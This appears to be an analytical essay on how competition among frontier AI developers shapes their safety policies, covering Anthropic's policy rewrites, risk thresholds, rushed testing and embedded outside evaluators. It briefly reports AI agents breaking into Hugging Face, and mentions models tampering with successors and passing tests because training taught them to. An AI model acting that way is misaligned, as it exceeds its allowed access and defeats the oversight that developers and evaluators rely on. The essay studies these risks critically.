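Williams and colleagues describe two ways that even perfect assessments could lower standards across the industry. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. In the slower version, each company makes a change that adds very little risk, and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of these companies, has itself warned of this "risk creep".

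Other industries rarely reason this way. An airline probably couldn't persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. This comparison can only raise standards, which could fall if new systems were compared with the worst existing one instead.

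### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading towards imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened this exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

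The February 2026 rewrite went further and removed the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

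Williams and Freund explain that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

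Anthropic also had a reason to change its policy that had little to do with competitors. Under the old policy, if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company an incentive not to make the declaration, and that failing to make it could have misled everyone about the risk.

The new policy includes a check on the marginal-risk argument. It applies if Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the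 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Normally, they only receive it.

This is a better procedure than OpenAI's because people with no day-to-day responsibility for the product have to agree. But its substance is weaker, since Anthropic doesn't have to keep its safeguards above its rivals' and the policy sets no limit on how much risk a release may add. The check also depends on Anthropic first admitting that the industry's risk is high. In 2026 it rated the risk from all four of its threats as low or very low, so it apparently hasn't needed the procedure yet.

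Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect. The two came to prefer the new policy because they disliked the alternatives more. Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

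Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that a company free to rewrite its promise at that point hasn't made one. If a leading company's model crosses a threshold but doesn't seem harmful, thezvi now expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies should sometimes follow a rule even after it has come to look foolish, because they are likely to rationalise when they are in a hurry to release.

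The two sides agree on more than it seems, since Williams and Freund also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The remaining complaint is about honesty, that many people understood the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Does a careful company do more good at the frontier?

Anthropic's collective action argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. If that claim is true, it could justify some releases that add risk, because the company needs customers and revenue to stay at the frontier.

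Suppose a careful company's own models add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and its presence adds another 0.6 by making everyone else move faster. To do more good than harm, leaving ordinary benefits aside, the company has to lower the risk from the rest of the industry by more than one point. That is more than a tenth of the industry's risk if that risk is 10%, but more than half if it is 2%. The argument for taking part is therefore easier to accept for people who think AI is very dangerous, which helps explain why some of the people most worried about AI are building it.

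The case that a company can influence its rivals is fairly good. According to Williams and Freund, other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and those companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has also promised that if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it.

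But influence can spread bad practices as well as good ones, so someone who credits Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks should also be willing to blame it if the frameworks weaken. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind introduced similar language in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. This order doesn't prove that any company copied another, but Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports it introduced.

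Safety research gives the company a second way to lower the industry's risk. Companies at the frontier see new dangers first and can find out what it takes to control them. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which an outsider could hardly have measured.

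A group doesn't have to build frontier models to study them. The UK's AISI built the hardest hacking test for OpenAI's models without training a competing model, and METR, an outside group, found faults in Anthropic's report. Such groups do need access, which the companies control. Some frontier safety work also repairs damage that frontier development caused. OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. That work was necessary, but it would be odd to count all of it as a benefit of OpenAI being at the frontier.

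The evidence on speed is the least favourable. In Gan's model, adding a third company makes the race faster and more dangerous. This depends on the model's assumptions, but every model in which more competitors mean more haste gives a similar result. Anthropic can avoid helping its rivals by keeping an AI model internal, as it did with Model 2, but that model may still speed up Anthropic's own work.

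A company might reply that leaving the race would do little to slow it, since its staff and investors would move to its rivals. That is plausible for money and computing power, but less so for researchers who joined because they thought the company was unusually careful.

The argument also assumes that a company which slows down loses its place. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it still released the most capable model it had ever deployed widely, so a short delay evidently didn't push it out of the race. Two weeks is much less than the pause Anthropic's old policy might have required, though, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop its models from attacking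 outside systems.

Even if a company must stay at the frontier, it doesn't have to release every model on the earliest possible date. It also has to keep acting carefully, and if it matches its rivals' pace and safeguards to keep up, it is no longer more careful than they are.

One version of the argument avoids this problem. Suppose a company's model carries a 1% risk of serious accidents and a rival's carries 2%, and that 60% of the company's users would otherwise choose the rival's. If accidents rise in proportion to use, the release adds 1 percentage point of risk and removes 1.2, so it slightly reduces the total. This is a good reason to sell a safer product but not to relax safeguards, because if the company let its own risk rise to 2%, the same release would increase the total by 0.8 points.

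### Should rivals' recklessness count at all?

One critic rejects marginal-risk reasoning altogether. He imagines a laboratory with security so poor that its virus research has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and which then discovers that another laboratory is equally careless. Nobody would think this made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable, because people don't normally excuse someone for endangering lives on the grounds that others do too. A company that relies on this excuse also makes it harder for everyone to agree to stop.

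The critic adds two practical objections. First, there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so one company's share of the danger can't be negligible. If the whole industry's risk of causing human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too. Second, a company can satisfy any limit on the risk added per release by splitting an advance into smaller releases. If the limit is 0.5%, ten releases that each add 0.38% all pass, while a single release that adds about the same total risk, 3.7%, fails.

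The objection about shares needs a correction, which the critic accepted. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. With three, it is 89.3%, so the third developer adds 2.9 percentage points. But if each developer's chance of building such an AI were 1%, the third developer would add almost exactly a third of the total risk. A small share is therefore little reassurance, because a developer's share is small mainly when disaster is already close to certain.

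The laboratory example is convincing because accidents at two laboratories are separate events, so s is 0. In the library example, s is close to 1, because a reader who can't borrow the book can buy the same one. The critic is right about accidents and loss of control, but for misuse, ignoring what attackers can already get would be a mistake. For example, a filter that blocks questions any downloadable model answers well will stop very few terrorists, and it will inconvenience biologists.

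The argument is strongest when the competitor's model can already be downloaded. That leaves less to guess, because the model exists, nobody can recall it, and anyone can test what it does. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to protect its own weights from theft, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. It is less clear whether the code also allows this comparison for other safeguards.

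Defenders also point out that absolute risk is very hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened, while comparing risk against a baseline may still be possible. Williams and colleagues accept this and think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general. They object to using competitors as the baseline, and a fixed baseline avoids that problem.

thezvi approves of reporting both absolute and marginal risk, as Anthropic does. The two figures answer different questions. An added risk of 0.38% may show that one company could achieve little by holding back alone, while an absolute risk of 2% shows that the industry's conduct is unacceptable if 2% is too much. A company that publishes only the first figure leaves out the reason why anyone should want to change the second.

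The argument may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues note that the case for liability could be particularly strong against a company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them in response to a competitor. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already built safeguards against it.

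## How does competitive pressure bias the analysis itself?

In the two-company game, the companies release early even though they know the odds of disaster. Competition can also distort a company's estimate of those odds, leading it to believe that a dangerous release is safe. Liability helps much less with this problem, because a company that puts the chance of disaster at almost zero also expects to pay almost nothing in damages.

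### The unilateralist's curse

A group can make this mistake even if every member is honest and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Since the estimates contain random errors, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member has overestimated by enough. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

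Let V be the action's true value, and let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, the chance that a single agent wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose a release has a true net value of −1, and each company's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A company wrongly estimates a net benefit when its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five companies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%. The highest of the five estimates averages about 0.16, so the most optimistic company typically expects a small net benefit from a harmful release.

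| Companies | Chance that at least one releases by mistake | Estimate each must demand to bring that back to 16% | Chance of a mistake if every estimate is also 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.39 | 52% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.59 | 67% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.83 | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.12 | 98% |

Companies can correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they release. If all five release only when their estimate is above about 0.83, the chance of a mistake falls back to 16%. Society would lose little, because at least one of the five would still approve a release with a true value of +1 more than 98% of the time. But competition also discourages this correction, because each company would turn down such a release 43% of the time, up from 16%, and a rival could then take its customers. If only one of the five raises its threshold, the chance of a mistaken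 release falls only from 58% to 52%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it. Such an agent works out what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and uses that lower figure to decide whether to act. In their example, where the true value is drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

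The curse applies fully only if one release is enough to do the harm. That is roughly true of open weights, since a single download site can supply every attacker. It is less true of accidents, because one company's faulty model doesn't cause the accidents that the other four companies' models would have caused.

The errors also have to be independent. AI companies read each other's research and use some of the same tests, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If half the variance in each company's error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five went wrong would be 41%. If all of the variance did, the chance would be 16%, but a mistake would lead all five to release.

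The same arithmetic applies to a joint pause that any one company can end. If the pause's true value is +1 and five companies judge it independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly consider it harmful and have a reason to end it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action does more good than harm. A possible example is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against. Bostrom and colleagues respond that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Commercial pressure, however, mostly pushes AI companies toward release. If it raises every estimate by 0.5, the chance that at least one of five companies releases by mistake rises from 58% to 84%.

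### Less time for tests

A company that stops testing a model early can end up with too favourable an estimate of its risks. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days allowed for the o3 model with six months for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." All three articles draw on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence from several witnesses.

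OpenAI's explanation was that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But software can't so easily invent a test for an ability nobody has thought of, and people still have to investigate strange results.

Three days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety summary, and called the early version experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August. In each case, the company decided whether its model needed a report and when to publish it. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests while the release decision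 is recent, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

Anthropic has also tested some models less. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that company policy required no new tests for Claude Opus 4.1 because the model was not notably more capable than Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. This explanation is fairly convincing because Anthropic had written the rule beforehand.

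Claude Opus 4.8 came out only six weeks after Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's safety documentation, thezvi regrets that Anthropic skipped a number of manual tests on the grounds that Claude Mythos Preview was more capable. He mostly accepts the reasoning but warns about double counting. If a company withholds a strong model because it is dangerous, it can't also cite that model as evidence that releasing a weaker one adds little risk, since attackers don't have the strong model. He doesn't think Anthropic made that mistake with Opus 4.8.

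Testing less often can improve the tests. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. It had finished one round three days late to get better performance out of the model. It also admitted that some earlier tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

Losing testing time matters if it makes a test less likely to find an ability the model has. A company whose tests found no dangerous ability would report that result in the same words whether the tests were thorough or hasty. Executives who read only that sentence could sincerely believe that a hasty test was as informative as a thorough one.

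### Choosing among estimates

Hurried people also tend to check bad news more carefully than good news. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the company accepts any reassuring result but reruns the test up to twice when the result is alarming, it will clear the dangerous model 49% of the time. Each rerun may be reasonable, since tests are often faulty. The error comes from not also rerunning the test after reassuring results.

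The same thing can happen when experts disagree. If five employees independently estimate the value of the −1 release and the executives rely on the most favourable estimate, they will approve it 58% of the time, compared with about 1% if they rely on the average.

Small biases also multiply. An estimate of the risk from bioterrorism may be the product of six factors, and an analyst who sets each one 20% too low will estimate the risk at about a quarter of its true value, though no single factor would look unreasonable. In the earlier example of a model that finds security flaws, lowering the risk estimate by a tenth was enough to make general release look better than restricted access.

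There is evidence of weak methods but little direct evidence of favouritism. The staff survey that METR criticised had a further weakness, because respondents' livelihoods depended on the company they were helping to assess. However, when senior staff disagreed about the risk of misalignment in summer 2026, Anthropic chose the higher rating.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A company can also change the standard a model has to meet, rather than its estimates. Anthropic did this in May 2026 with its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Until then, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since 26 May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise to cross it. The model would have to enable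 a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without the help of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need.

Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 presented the new wording as a clarification of what the company had always meant. Anthropic believed its past arguments that a model fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. thezvi thinks the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy, and he objects to calling the change a clarification. He thinks a well-funded state might succeed with a team of second-rank virologists, and that besides the shortage of brilliant specialists, many smaller obstacles protect the world.

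He is right about the ability required, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading expert. But "strictly" goes too far, because the new threshold covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far worse ones.

In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Such models may well have crossed the old threshold, so calling the change a "clarification" is hard to defend.

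Anthropic's reason for the change is less clear. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its release probably didn't depend on the new wording. The timing of the much stronger Fable 5 looks more suspicious, because Anthropic announced it by 10 June, about two weeks after the revision. But under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold would have required the company to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to work out which routes to such weapons were most worrying. It would not have had to pause, so it had less to gain from rewording the threshold than it would have had under its old policy.

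Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in one year. In April it specified that doubling the pace meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross this part of the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI systems doing research brought it back to normal. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the model would not have crossed this part of the threshold.

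Anthropic's reasoning is sensible up to a point. The threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and a constant pace isn't one. A model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost would also still cross the threshold. However, crossing it can trigger a compulsory outside review, so the company has an interest in where the threshold is set. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and the company estimated that this had less than doubled its research speed.

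Anthropic's earlier policy changes around Claude Opus 4 show the same pattern. In 2023 the company promised to define its next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. It dropped that commitment in March 2025. On 14 May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company at the time. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may be correct, but the argument is less convincing because Anthropic made it so close to the release.

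In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* and left it to other policies. This could be a sensible decision to focus on the worst dangers, or a way to avoid a limit that its models would soon reach.

The main innocent explanation for changing thresholds is that early ones were often badly specified. Anthropic's first policy required stricter protections for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, was not dangerous enough to need those protections, and made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. Critics can also misread such changes. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one critic apologised after concluding that the company had not clearly moved a threshold, though he still thought it had either used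 a bad test or failed to explain itself.

thezvi makes a good point in the companies' defence: if nobody could ever loosen a rule, nobody would dare to write a strict one. He wants the bar for loosening to be much higher when a release is pending. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold even if, on a literal reading, it hasn't.

### Profit and doubt inside the company

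The people who estimate a release's benefits usually share in them. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the good it does by staying at the frontier, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes the critic Oliver Habryka as saying that the senior staff who helped draft the original policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. None of this proves that their estimates are wrong, but in most fields people with so much at stake would not be the only judges of whether benefits justify risks to others.

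Who takes part in the analysis can bias the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought acting would be wrong. Likewise, people who think frontier models are too dangerous to build seldom found companies that build them, and some who join one eventually leave. WDBO (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. If five employees value a release at −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, their average is −1. If the two most worried employees resign, the average rises to 0.

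Employees who stay may have little influence. At Anthropic, the two executives who approve a Risk Report see internal criticism of it but don't have to act on it. Staff can report breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they can also raise possible breaches informally. But someone who thinks the company has followed its rules and still underestimated a risk can only try to persuade the people in charge. In November, employees feared that unreleased models were too dangerous, and Anthropic announced its pause within a week. Those employees may have persuaded the executives, or the executives may have already shared their view.

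### Telling bias from honest revision

Costly delays are the best evidence that competition doesn't decide everything. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic did not release Model 2. In April, thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's November pause could meet that condition, depending on how long it lasts and how much business the company loses.

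Such delays show that a company can act on a high estimate of risk, but they don't show that its other estimates are unbiased. The direction in which it revises its safety rules is better evidence of bias. If the original thresholds were as likely to be too loose as too strict, honest corrections should tighten some and loosen others. Anthropic loosened the requirements described above, but it also added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for help to state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews.

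The timing of a threshold revision is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because if a company releases a model every six weeks, a revision on a random date has a one-in-six chance of falling in the week before a release. A better test is for the company to apply both the old and new thresholds to the next model and publish both results, as thezvi suggested for Opus 4.8. If the results are the same, the revision didn't help that release, and if they differ, readers can judge the reasons for the revision.

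A company could similarly check shortened testing by running the fast procedure on an older model whose dangerous abilities it already knows. If a week of automated tests finds everything that six months of work found, OpenAI's explanation is right.

Developers should keep a record of how their risk estimates turned out, because honest errors should be too high about as often as too low. Three of Anthropic's four risk ratings rose between February and August, but this is poor evidence that the earlier ratings were too optimistic, because its models had also become stronger. Its decision to revise the February rating for known kinds of weapons upward is much better evidence, because the old and new ratings covered the same models at the same date. One such correction can't establish a pattern, but ten in the same direction would.

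A pattern of optimism alone wouldn't show that competition caused it, since people are often too optimistic about their own work. An investigator could test for the effect of competition by comparing models with a launch date to equally capable models the company doesn't plan to release, such as Model 2. If the company tested the models with a launch date less and rated their risks lower, and the gap widened whenever a rival was about to launch, honest revision would be a poor explanation.

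## What would let companies act on an honest analysis during a race?

A company that concludes a release is too dangerous may lose customers if it acts on that conclusion. It may also doubt that its rivals would hold back, or its own analysis may have started from a biased estimate. These problems need different remedies, and most of the arrangements that companies and governments tried or proposed in 2026 deal with only one or two of them.

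### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises help when rivals don't trust each other, because a company that promises to wait only if its competitors wait doesn't risk falling behind alone.

In the two-company game, each company earns 4.96 units if both wait and 4.6 if both release now, so both would gain slightly by exchanging such promises. But a company that secretly broke its promise would earn 9.78. Suppose that if the rival discovers the plan in time, it releases too, and both earn 4.6. If d is the chance of discovery, keeping the promise pays only when

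4.6d + 9.78(1 − d) < 4.96

so d has to be above 93%. If a disaster would cost each company 400 units instead of 20, a 17% chance of discovery is enough. Companies that mostly fear for their market share therefore need almost perfect monitoring, while companies that fear for their own survival can manage with much less.

Anthropic made promises of this kind when it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

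| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
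| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The third of these situations would be the easiest for Anthropic to recognise, because companies often publish their safeguards, but that promise doesn't require a delay. To know that it was in the lead, Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its rivals have not released or even finished. For example, an outsider who judged OpenAI by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's hardest test network, would have badly underestimated the company, because Sol's successor solved it every time about two months later.

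The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and Anthropic were 90% sure of each, independently, it would be only 59% sure of all five. To be 95% sure of all five, it would have to be 99% sure of each. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. A company that wants to release a model can easily resolve such doubt in its own favour.

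Neither promise to delay covers the most dangerous kind of race, in which a careless rival is close behind, but the promises could still do some good before a race reaches that point. If every rival that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can prove that its safeguards are strong, Anthropic has to match them or wait. Careful companies therefore have some reason to make their safety work easy to check, although proof from one company isn't enough if another can't provide it. They also need someone their competitors trust to vouch for that work.

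### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can help with both bias and mistrust if they have enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the model may have been working inside the company for a long time, with opportunities to tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators can't check those by testing the model alone.

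In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

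OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study models' behaviour and internals. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

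| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of print | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff that OpenAI won't confirm | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
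| What the evaluators can still publish | Their main conclusions, and whether these depend on redacted evidence | How redactions and refusals limit their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how that affected their conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities when searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed.

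Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because those are the models that worried employees in November. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them, but rival companies and the public won't.

Evaluators' access to staff is another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators see what they are missing, and that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied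 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, but an employee who fears for their job is unlikely to raise a concern with evaluators if doing so alerts OpenAI.

Some evidence already suggests that deeper access changes what evaluators find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. The company removed nothing, but readers can't learn much from the absence of harsh reviews when a company can suppress them.

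Under the new terms, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic has an interest in that question, an answer from disinterested reviewers is useful.

Readers can check that answer only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it means competition limits the evidence that could build trust between competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another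 expert might have read it differently.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor checks claims against agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may also do well on behavioural tests because training taught it to. Evaluators are therefore more useful for checking simple facts, such as whether a company paused a training run, than for judging whether a model is safe. They could still help with a conditional promise to wait, which depends mostly on such facts.

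Evaluators check and report, but the company can ignore them and release the model even if they are highly critical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) sees this as the main flaw. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

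Some of the terms published since then address this. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR's finding about the threshold also suggests that METR hasn't simply adopted its host's view. But Anthropic and OpenAI invited these evaluators in, and unless a law requires it, the companies don't have to invite them back.

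### Amodei's case for slowing down

Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit, but someone has to set that limit. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

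A limit that applies to all companies directly reduces the incentive to rush, because a company that slows down no longer falls behind its rivals. In Gan's model, a shared rule lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. He believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He also cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Others in the industry had already reached similar views. In July, Axios quoted Altman as saying that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, and OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

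Amodei doesn't think the people who called for a pause in 2023 were right at the time. He argues that the models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

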